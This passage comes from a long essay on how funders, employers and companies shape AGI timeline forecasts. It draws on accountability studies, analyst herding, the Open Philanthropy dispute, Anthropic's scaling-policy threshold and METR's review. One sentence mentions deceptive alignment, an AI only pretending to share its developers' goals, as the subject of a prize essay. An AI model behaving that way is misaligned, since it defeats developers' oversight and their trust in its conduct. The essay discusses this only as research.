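Funders can also change what people think without rejecting anyone, because applicants often know what the funder believes. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant whose politics were liberal, conservative or unknown.

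Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion. Two coders then scored these thoughts for complexity, meaning how far a person recognised several sides of an issue and connected them.

| Expected listener | Complexity of thoughts (1–7) | Opinion (1–7, higher is more liberal) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 4.80 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 |
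| A conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 |

People who knew the listener's political views shifted towards those views. Those who didn't know the listener's views thought in a more complex way, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections from any direction.

The other half gave their opinions first and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. They didn't shift significantly towards the listener, but having to justify themselves made their thoughts simpler. For example, those who expected a listener of unknown views scored 1.39 for complexity, compared with 1.64 for those who expected no conversation. They seem to have put their effort into defending what they had already said. A researcher who has published a date may likewise respond to a sceptical funder by looking for more reasons to support that date.

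Tetlock and colleagues found that people shifted towards the listener's view only if they had thought first, and that the shift shrank when the researchers accounted for the thoughts those people had listed. The researchers had expected the shift to be automatic, whether or not people had time to think, but concluded that participants had tried to understand the listener's view and partly adopted it. Someone who spends a month preparing a grant application could partly adopt a funder's timelines in the same way, and would not be lying when they later stated a similar date.

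The experiment is only indirect evidence about AGI forecasts. The policy questions had no correct answers, and complex thinking isn't the same as accurate thinking. Even the group with the most complex thinking scored barely above 2 on a seven-point scale. The participants also had no money at stake, so the study can't show how strongly a large grant would affect people.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think self-critically if they learn about it before forming an opinion. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has views that people don't know, and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular conclusion. Tetlock later said in an interview quoted by the Association for Psychological Science that most forms of accountability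 do not improve judgement.

A funder could meet most of these conditions by asking for an applicant's reasoning before revealing its own forecast. Open Philanthropy sometimes tried this, as when one of its staff refused to give an opinion to researchers it funded. But it also published Cotra's report, which any applicant could read. Publishing a funder's reasoning lets critics correct it but also shows applicants what the funder would like to hear.

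Rewarding accuracy is another possible remedy. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports that forecasters who had to answer for both their reasoning and their results were more accurate than those who answered only for their reasoning. They also shared knowledge better than those who answered only for results. A funder can judge reasoning about AGI today, but until AGI arrives it can judge results only on nearer-term questions, such as benchmark scores.

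### Careers on Wall Street

Some of the best evidence on career risk comes from security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts (ones far from the consensus), even at the same level of accuracy. They also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often.

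A young AI safety researcher on a one-year contract may have a career reason to forecast what everyone else does. If that forecast is wrong, they share the blame with the whole field, whereas a future employer may remember a mistake they made alone.

The study doesn't prove that fear of dismissal kept analysts near the consensus. Beginners may copy others because they know less, which can be sensible. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts with more experience and better accuracy records were more likely to make bold forecasts. That fits both explanations, because experienced analysts have safer jobs and probably more ability. People who leave the profession are also hard to trace, so some who seemed to lose their jobs may have found better ones.

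In a second study, *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) tracked the careers of roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious house. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast higher earnings than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy did less to protect analysts' careers, and optimism did more, when they covered companies whose shares their employer was helping to sell.

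Hong and Kubik mention a well-known example from the 1990s. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, used traditional valuation models and would not go along with companies' optimistic projections. After he left, the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow those projections, so it didn't have to persuade Cohen to change his numbers.

A modest preference can have a large effect when employers apply it repeatedly. Suppose half the people in a profession are optimists, and optimists are 1.9 times as likely as others to pass each of two stages of promotion. Optimists will then make up 66% of those who pass the first stage and 78% of those who pass both. This can happen without anyone changing a forecast, and everyone at the top may be sincere.

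Employers on Wall Street could compare earnings forecasts with actual earnings every few months, and they still rewarded optimism. People who employ AGI forecasters have much less evidence about who is accurate, so other considerations, such as whether a date suits the organisation's plans, could matter more. But we can't infer from this study of Wall Street which date a particular funder would prefer.

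### Did late timelines control the money?

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people to correct his beliefs about Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he accused it of expecting AGI too late, putting too little probability on AI destroying humanity, and letting these mistakes control its funding. He recalled its staff telling him in person that his institute's chances of a grant would depend on the outlook represented by Cotra's report and Carlsmith's, which gave a 5% chance of catastrophe.

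Yudkowsky wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT, people with shorter timelines and greater fears had been able to direct substantial amounts of money, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff were free to argue for those views was not enough.

He blamed the funder more than Cotra because, in his view, people who select or reward someone for an opinion are more responsible than the person who holds it. He described the staff as earnest, but thought they had never understood how hard it is to form beliefs "that aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

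This principle makes sense because a funder sees every application and can notice that it keeps choosing people who agree with it, whereas a forecaster sees only their own work. But the principle applies only if the funder did select for late dates, and it doesn't excuse a forecaster's own mistakes. Cotra, for example, decided for herself how to adjust the data on algorithmic progress.

Few of the people who replied were neutral, because several had worked for Open Philanthropy or received funding from it, and Yudkowsky's institute had applied for funding. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI conceded that a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's outlook in about 2020, but said this left out a lot of disagreement. Only Cotra's report had a median about 30 years away, while another gave much later dates and a third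 much earlier ones.

The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that in 2017 close advisers to the staff had expected AGI within 10 to 20 years. The confidentiality at the 2018 talk could explain why outsiders heard less about such views. But Yudkowsky had already said that private disagreement wouldn't change his mind, so these replies couldn't meet the standard he had set.

Holden Karnofsky oversaw the organisation's AI work from 2016 to 2022. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. By the time of the dispute he had moved to more than 50% by about 2031, and he accepted that his old forecast might fairly be called bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He denied that it had led to bad decisions. He had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if AGI was ten, five or three years away, and he thought a 10% chance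 by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action.

A funder whose median forecast for AGI is late can still have reason to pay for work on early AGI. Cotra's 2020 forecast implied about a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Suppose one grant does five units of good if transformative AI arrives by then and none otherwise, while another does one unit of good only if it arrives later. The first grant's expected value is about 1.25 units, and the second's is at most about 0.75.

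| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Value of the grant for early AI | Value of the grant for late AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.60 × 5 = 3.00 | 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 |

Both funders choose the grant for early AI, but the funder with shorter timelines values it 2.4 times as much and might take money from other causes to make more grants like it. So the organisation's late median could have reduced its total spending on AI without changing which AI projects it preferred.

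Buck Shlegeris argued that Open Philanthropy did reason in roughly this way. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he would have given AI a lower priority if he had thought AGI before 2036 was less than 10% likely. Shlegeris also thought that the organization's AI safety grants would have been very different if the staff had assumed that AGI was more than 30 years away and the risk below 10%. This is good evidence against the claim that a 2050 date determined the grants, but it also confirms that forecasts affected how much money went to AI.

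Karnofsky added that people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted him to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. He thought that would often have been worse, even if AGI was close. He compared himself to a trader who can decide whether to buy a share without a full forecast of its price. A funder can make good decisions with a poor forecast, but Yudkowsky also worried about how the forecast affected everyone else, including applicants who tried to fit it.

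Another reply concerned Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Davidson's model gave earlier dates than Cotra's because it included the speed-up that AI would give to AI research before it became transformative. The timing might suggest that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines were respectable, but an engineer who worked on it wrote that the basic model and argument existed by December 2021, and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. The former Center for Human-Compatible AI researcher also doubted that a large, badly run organisation could notice a change in public opinion, rewrite its strategy and polish a long report within two months.

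The report therefore shows that Open Philanthropy was funding research that pointed to earlier dates before such forecasts became fashionable. It doesn't show that this research guided much spending before ChatGPT, which is what Yudkowsky had asked about.

None of these replies compares the applicants the funder accepted with those it rejected. Testing for selection would require the applicants' timelines and an independent rating of their proposals. If applicants with early dates were rejected more often than applicants with late dates and equally good proposals, Yudkowsky would have strong evidence. Nobody in the dispute made this comparison, and usually only the funder has the records to make it.

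### A prize for changing the funder's mind

Yudkowsky also pointed to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, although his charge was mainly about an earlier period. The contest invited essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or on the probability of humanity suffering an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI. Six essays would share $225,000. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it raised points that changed a judge's beliefs (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

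The judges were all staff of the organisation, which kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. But it announced that the judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, and said that its published research broadly represented their views. Entrants therefore had a good idea of what the judges thought, which in Tetlock's terms made the judges closer to a known audience than an unknown one.

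Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another winner argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, was less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the 2022 tournament, whose superforecasters had been far less worried than Open Philanthropy's staff. Yudkowsky complained that all the money had predictably gone to people arguing for later AGI or lower risk.

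Schukraft agreed that the winners were more sceptical of the risks than the organisation was, but wasn't surprised, because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their views. That doesn't fully explain the result, because a judge who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2043 could have moved much further up than down. An essay arguing for 80% would have been at least as strong a challenge as one arguing for 5%.

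How suspicious the result is depends on the share of good essays that leaned the same way as the winners. If the judges had no preference and chose the six winners independently, that share would determine the chance that all six leaned that way.

| Share of good entries arguing for later AGI or lower risk | Chance that all six winners did |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |

Nobody has published that share. Most people who disagree with a worried funder may well be less worried than the funder, in which case the result needs no special explanation.

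At least one good essay that argued for earlier dates, Hobbhahn's critique of the biological anchors report, won no prize in the contest. But the essay may look better in hindsight than it did in 2023. The contest is also weak evidence about timelines in particular because, as one disappointed entrant pointed out, five of the six winners wrote about risk.

Yudkowsky suspected that Open Philanthropy had also influenced the superforecasters, by signalling that it wanted disagreement in favour of later dates. The evidence for this is poor. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, and did not recommend $6.3 million in grants to the institute until two months after it ended. A commenter also noted that the superforecasters had expected far lower training costs than Cotra. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they would probably have moved closer to her figure. The simpler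 explanation is that they underestimated AI progress, like most people outside the field.

In the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023), the philosopher David Thorstad objected before the contest deadline that a judging panel made up only of staff was likely to reinforce what the staff already believed. He wrote that a foundation would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on such a panel and fill the rest with outside experts. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink but replied that the aim was to change the staff's minds, and outsiders couldn't easily judge what would do that.

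Each was right about a different aim. Only the staff can say what persuades them, but people who share a blind spot will tend to mark down essays that expose it. A mixed panel could have given some prizes to essays that persuaded the staff and others to essays the outsiders judged correct. The organisation could then have learned something about its biases from any difference between the two sets of winners.

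Prizes also affect people who never enter. Zach Stein-Perlman, who thought several of the winning essays were weak, worried that readers would defer to them because the organisation had high status. Schukraft had tried to prevent this by warning in the announcement that the judges didn't endorse every argument and that another panel might have chosen differently. But readers tend to remember who won. A funder can therefore add to peer pressure, since its choices affect which views colleagues take seriously.

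### When money prefers an early date

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, had made nearly the opposite complaint six years earlier. In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), she argued that predictions of early AI attract more funding, because a project looks more valuable if it can succeed soon. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and the European Union later backed the project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Nobody had simulated a human brain by 2019. Taylor was also suspicious of organisations that say AGI is near but keep their reasons secret, since outsiders can't tell a real secret from an excuse.

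She identifies a motive for exaggeration, but a motive doesn't prove that any particular forecast is wrong. AI has since advanced faster than most people with long timelines expected, so someone who in 2019 predicted early AGI to raise money might still have been closer to the truth than a disinterested colleague. Yudkowsky's charge has the same limitation, because a funder might prefer late dates for bad reasons and those dates could still be correct.

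Taylor and Yudkowsky can both be right because funders want different things. Investors in an AI company hope for large returns within a few years, so its founders benefit from saying AGI is close. A foundation that wants professors to respect its new field may be more comfortable with a date several decades away. An academic asking for a 20-year research programme also has reason to hope AGI won't arrive within five years.

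One funder can reward both early and late forecasts. Open Philanthropy aimed many grants at the possibility of early AGI, so an applicant in 2020 could gain by describing work that would matter if AGI came within 15 years, but might have lost credibility by saying that AGI would most likely come that soon. The safest answer would have been a late median with a substantial chance of early arrival, which is roughly what Cotra had published. Many people may have sincerely believed this, but an ambitious applicant would have had reason to say it even without believing it.

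Wall Street analysts faced a similar mix of incentives. Inexperienced analysts risked their jobs by straying from the consensus, but analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to advance in their careers. An analyst could respond to both incentives by being slightly more optimistic than everyone else. If many did so, the consensus would become more optimistic, and the next analyst would start from that new consensus.

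Funders also face peer pressure, which can affect how much they give. One participant in the 2025 dispute had heard that academics dismissed Yudkowsky's institute as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility if it seemed too close to them. The participant also recalled reading in a grant report that Open Philanthropy could have given the institute anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure partly for the signal it would send. Others disputed this account of Open Philanthropy's motives, and part of it is rumour. If it is right, academics who controlled none of the money influenced the size of the grant, and their ridicule cost the institute up to $1 million.

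Opposite pressures don't necessarily cancel out. If company founders tend to give dates that are too early and foundation staff dates that are too late, the average of their forecasts might be about right, but few people hear all of them. Someone who follows only one group will get a biased impression and find plenty of sincere people who agree with it.

Following forecasters as they change jobs may help distinguish pressure from selection. If their forecasts move towards a new employer's views soon after they arrive, the employer or their new colleagues are probably influencing them. If their forecasts already matched before they applied, the employer is more likely to have selected them for their views, or they may have chosen the job because of those views. A dated public forecast from before the move would make this much easier to check, but many researchers have never published one.

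## Do people with influence owe the public more explicit forecasts?

Funders and employers influence other people's forecasts, but they also act on their own forecasts. In 2017 one of Mowshowitz's readers argued that people who make such decisions can fairly be asked to explain their forecasts. Mowshowitz had defended the AI researchers who fell silent when Yudkowsky questioned them publicly at a conference. The reader agreed that springing such a question on people at an informal social gathering would be rather unfair. But the reader believed that influential people had come to the conference to decide what to do about AI safety, so what they said on stage probably mattered a lot. They had claimed that AGI was very far off, and the reader thought it was fair to ask what model they had, even if the question embarrassed them.

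The reader did not think Yudkowsky was demanding that everyone have a model that produces numbers on request, or wanted to punish everyone who lacked one. The argument is about people with influence, and it supports asking for their reasons at least as much as for the dates they predict.

### When is the demand worth its cost?

The argument is that if an influential person's forecast steers money, policy or products, and other people suffer much of the harm when it is wrong, then those people can reasonably ask to see the forecast.

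The first assumption doesn't hold for every influential person. Karnofsky thought a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action, so his decision would have been the same at 20% or 50%. Here, outsiders learn more from the probability at which the decision would change than from an exact forecast.

Publishing a forecast is worthwhile if

q × L > c

where q is the chance that outsiders find and correct a serious error, L is the loss this prevents and c is the cost of publishing. A student who chooses the wrong degree because of a bad forecast might waste a year. If strangers have a 5% chance of correcting the error, publishing saves about two and a half weeks on average (0.05 × 52), and writing a careful forecast could take longer than that. A funder with $100 million to spend might waste a fifth of it because of a bad forecast. The same 5% chance is then worth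 $1 million.

These numbers are invented, but outsiders do sometimes find serious problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. One problem was a survey of how people used the company's models, which METR considered very weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

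The risks of publishing a forecast also grow with the forecaster's influence. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for the company's initial public offering, covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58–64 billion. A remark by the company's chief executive about when AGI will arrive could change how much buyers are willing to pay. It could also persuade rivals to move faster, although so many company heads have now predicted AGI that one more date would probably have little effect.

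Influential people may also exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the original October filing plays down the danger quite a lot. If he is right, investors could get an accurate impression of how fast AI is progressing but be misled about the risk. Readers should allow for a company's interests without discounting its forecasts too heavily, since Todd found company leaders' recent forecasts only slightly too optimistic.

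Vague statements can cause the same harms. A chief executive who says "AGI is coming soon" can move markets and alarm rivals, and nobody can check the claim afterwards. These harms are a better reason to say nothing than to be vague, but a company asking a government to act can hardly say nothing about what it expects.

### What Anthropic told the White House

Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations for a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March of that year, in response to the office's request for ideas. In its announcement of the submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It said these systems would, among other things, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and mathematics, and be able to use every interface available to a person doing digital work.

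This explicit forecast has a date and a fairly demanding definition, but no probability. "We expect" could mean 55% or 95%. The difference matters because Anthropic wanted the government to restrict chip exports, improve the security of AI models and build more energy infrastructure. Some of these measures would make sense even at 20%, while others might be justified only if the date was nearly certain.

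The forecast also changed as people repeated it. In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, Anthropic's announcement cited the essay but said the company "expected" such AI by early 2027. Semafor then reported that Amodei expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year", although a company may use a system internally for months before selling it.

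In December 2025 a commenter in the dispute about Open Philanthropy called Anthropic's date its "official public prediction", expected it to prove much too early, and wanted Cotra to get some credit for pushing against such forecasts. A year later the date looks much more reasonable. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is somewhat stricter than Anthropic's, and the forecast period ends almost a year later. On those figures Anthropic's date is probably too early, but perhaps by only a year or two.

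Amodei has since put more emphasis on the danger of rapid progress. In September 2026 he urged AI companies to slow down, warning that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). After early 2027, someone will have to decide whether the forecast came true. Anthropic could help by saying now which tests would show that an AI matches Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines".

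### OpenAI's goal for March 2028

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The first is a claim about what its AI can already do. The second is a goal with a date, but the company didn't say how likely it was to succeed. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced both goals in October 2025, he warned that the company might completely fail to meet them.

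A goal still contains some information about what a company believes, since few companies would publicly aim for something they thought impossible. Meeting one goal also makes the next more credible. Suppose a listener thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be a company that meets 80% of its goals or one that meets 30%. Before the first deadline, the listener should give a goal a 55% chance of success. After one success, the first kind of company is more likely (0.8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 73%), and the chance for the next goal rises to

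0.73 × 80% + 0.27 × 30% ≈ 66%

This overstates the case if an automated researcher is harder to build than an automated intern, as it presumably is. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the first goal, and "intern" can be interpreted loosely.

Announcing goals can be a good way to avoid making promises. Anthropic also does this in its safety roadmap, which describes what it hopes to achieve in security and related areas as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. But people who need to plan for an automated AI researcher also need to know the odds. OpenAI could keep its goal and add, for example, that it sees a 40% chance of meeting it.

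### Anthropic's safety threshold

In one case, a company's forecast affects its own obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which happens when

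- Anthropic can "observe or expect" progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and
- it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double speed, a year's progress would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

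The words "or expect" let a forecast trigger the threshold. This is sensible, because measuring a change in speed takes time and the safeguards may take just as long to build. But the policy doesn't say how probable the doubling has to be, or how soon it has to happen. One manager might "expect" a doubling that is 51% likely within two years, while another might wait until it is 90% likely within six months.

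Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an amended share filing from early November.

| Date (2026) | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
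| August | Private version of the same report | Best estimate just under 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended filing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is probably about twice as fast as before |
| 10 November | A further amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold because of the progress it expects, not because of what it has observed from current models |

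METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which could also describe 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

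### How METR reached its estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, and that their combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

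The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the growth rate had more than doubled. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

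The scores alone therefore don't establish that Anthropic had passed the threshold. METR's overall estimate was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This supports Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met based on what it expects.

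The public can't check most of METR's reasons. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

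Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also worked out what a doubling would imply about the company's researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold yearly gain. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, algorithms have to supply the rest of the 81-fold increase:

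81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's simple model gives researchers' labour and computing power for experiments equal weight in finding better algorithms. If only labour speeds up, it has to become nine times as fast, the square of three. The table applies the same calculation to METR's range, assuming that AI causes all of the acceleration.

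| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as fast |
| 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times as fast |

Cotra estimated the labour figure at roughly ten, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. But small changes in METR's estimate produce large changes in the last column, so a government could draw very different conclusions from the top and bottom rows.

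METR gave its range after seeing the redacted evidence, and wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing the evidence might therefore not narrow the range, but it would let other people check METR's interpretation rather than defer to it, as they have to now. Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz and Cotra all discussed much faster progress in November after the same assessment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. METR has become one of the most influential sources of evidence about timelines, and it has met much of the obligation that comes with that influence by publishing an interval, the results of other methods and a description of what it had to leave out.

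### What the forecast obliges Anthropic to do

Under its policy, Anthropic classifies any model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and has redactions that stop readers from judging its conclusions, Anthropic must get a full outside review. The reviewers must receive an almost unredacted report and are free to criticise it in public. Anthropic asks them to say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they matter to any disagreement. It also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and to pursue ambitious security research.

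This is a good compromise between publishing everything and asking the public to trust the company. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. But Anthropic still chooses them, with the approval of the trust that elects most of its board. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic has revised it four times since February.

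Another commitment depends on a forecast about competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's goal for 2028 is only a goal, but it makes such evidence harder to find, so announcing it can weaken Anthropic's reason to wait.

Anthropic's reasons for its November statement are hard to infer. Meeting the threshold brings extra duties, which gives the company a reason to deny having met it. But investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up its research, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons not to leave out bad news. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power, against third-quarter revenue of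 $17.0 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at that rate. A company would be unlikely to commit so much unless it expected enormous growth, but the commitments don't show when it expects AGI.

### Legal limits on corporate forecasts

US securities law requires companies that sell shares to disclose important facts, but it doesn't require them to predict when AGI will arrive, and it gives them reasons to be careful if they do. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits. Companies already listed on a stock exchange can usually rely on this protection if they label a statement as a forecast and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a company in Anthropic's position did not have this protection.

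That doesn't make every failed forecast illegal. Courts can still consider specific warnings, and an older Securities and Exchange Commission rule protects forecasts in a first registration statement if the company makes them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But investors can sue if the company made the statement misleading by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion. A company that said it expected progress to double, while concealing strong internal evidence against this, would risk such a suit.

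The law therefore encourages companies to have a basis for their forecasts, but it may also discourage them from giving probabilities. Lawyers have good reason to prefer "we may imminently meet the threshold" to "we give it a 70% chance by January", especially during an offering, because investors could ask where the 70% came from. These rules protect investors, so people who own no shares but would suffer if AI went badly wrong have to rely on other laws, voluntary policies and public pressure.

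### What it is fair to ask of whom

The head of an AI company who publicly forecasts an event can fairly be expected to define it, give a probability or range, and say whether any date is a forecast or a goal. The case is strongest when they use the date to ask a government for something. If a forecast triggers safety duties, the company should also publish how likely the event must be, and by when, to count as "expected". It can keep technical methods secret, as long as independent reviewers can see the evidence and report whether it supports the conclusion. During a share offering the company may have to say less, but it can define these terms in its safety policy beforehand.

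A large funder should publish the range of dates it uses for planning and explain which decisions would change if the range moved. Karnofsky's 10% threshold is a good model. Programme staff can still hear an applicant's reasoning before they discuss their own views.

A senior researcher's obligation to give a forecast depends on what they have said and who is acting on it. Someone who tells officials that AGI is decades away should be ready to explain why and give at least a rough range. Even a famous researcher can say "I don't know" if they have made no such claim.

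Researchers at companies may not be free to answer fully. In a forum discussion about whether such researchers should publicly call for AI development to stop, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that companies let employees speak to journalists partly because they trust those employees not to cause damaging headlines. Communications departments often require the right to edit podcasts. The researcher advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Another participant remembered being afraid to talk publicly while at OpenAI, often without being able to name anything worth fearing. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns, but this doesn't guarantee that they can discuss confidential evidence about timelines. The public can fairly ask company researchers whether they are giving their own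 view or their employer's, but their silence is weak evidence about what they believe.

Students don't owe the public a forecast. They may want one for their own decisions, and a supervisor can help them think it through, but if it is wrong, they are the ones most affected. An interviewer who asks an applicant for a timeline forecast can learn how the applicant reasons, but shouldn't hold "I haven't studied that" against them unless the job is to make forecasts.

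## How can a forecast be asked for and given well?

The wording of a question affects the forecast people give. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals several times since 2016. In the largest round, in October 2023, 2,778 people responded (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

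### The same question in different words

Yudkowsky cited the 2016 round, in which people asked about every *task* gave much earlier dates than people asked about every *occupation*. The gap returned in both later rounds, though the organisers told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not how soon employers would adopt it. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50%. The first response rate comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

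| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart. The early part of the forecast differed too, with the average reaching 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations. Asking about occupations made the predicted wait roughly four times as long at both points, so the wording matters even to a planner who cares only about early arrival.

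Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Besides the order of the questions, another difference was that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that people may think of physical work when they hear "occupation", or may answer about adoption despite the instructions.

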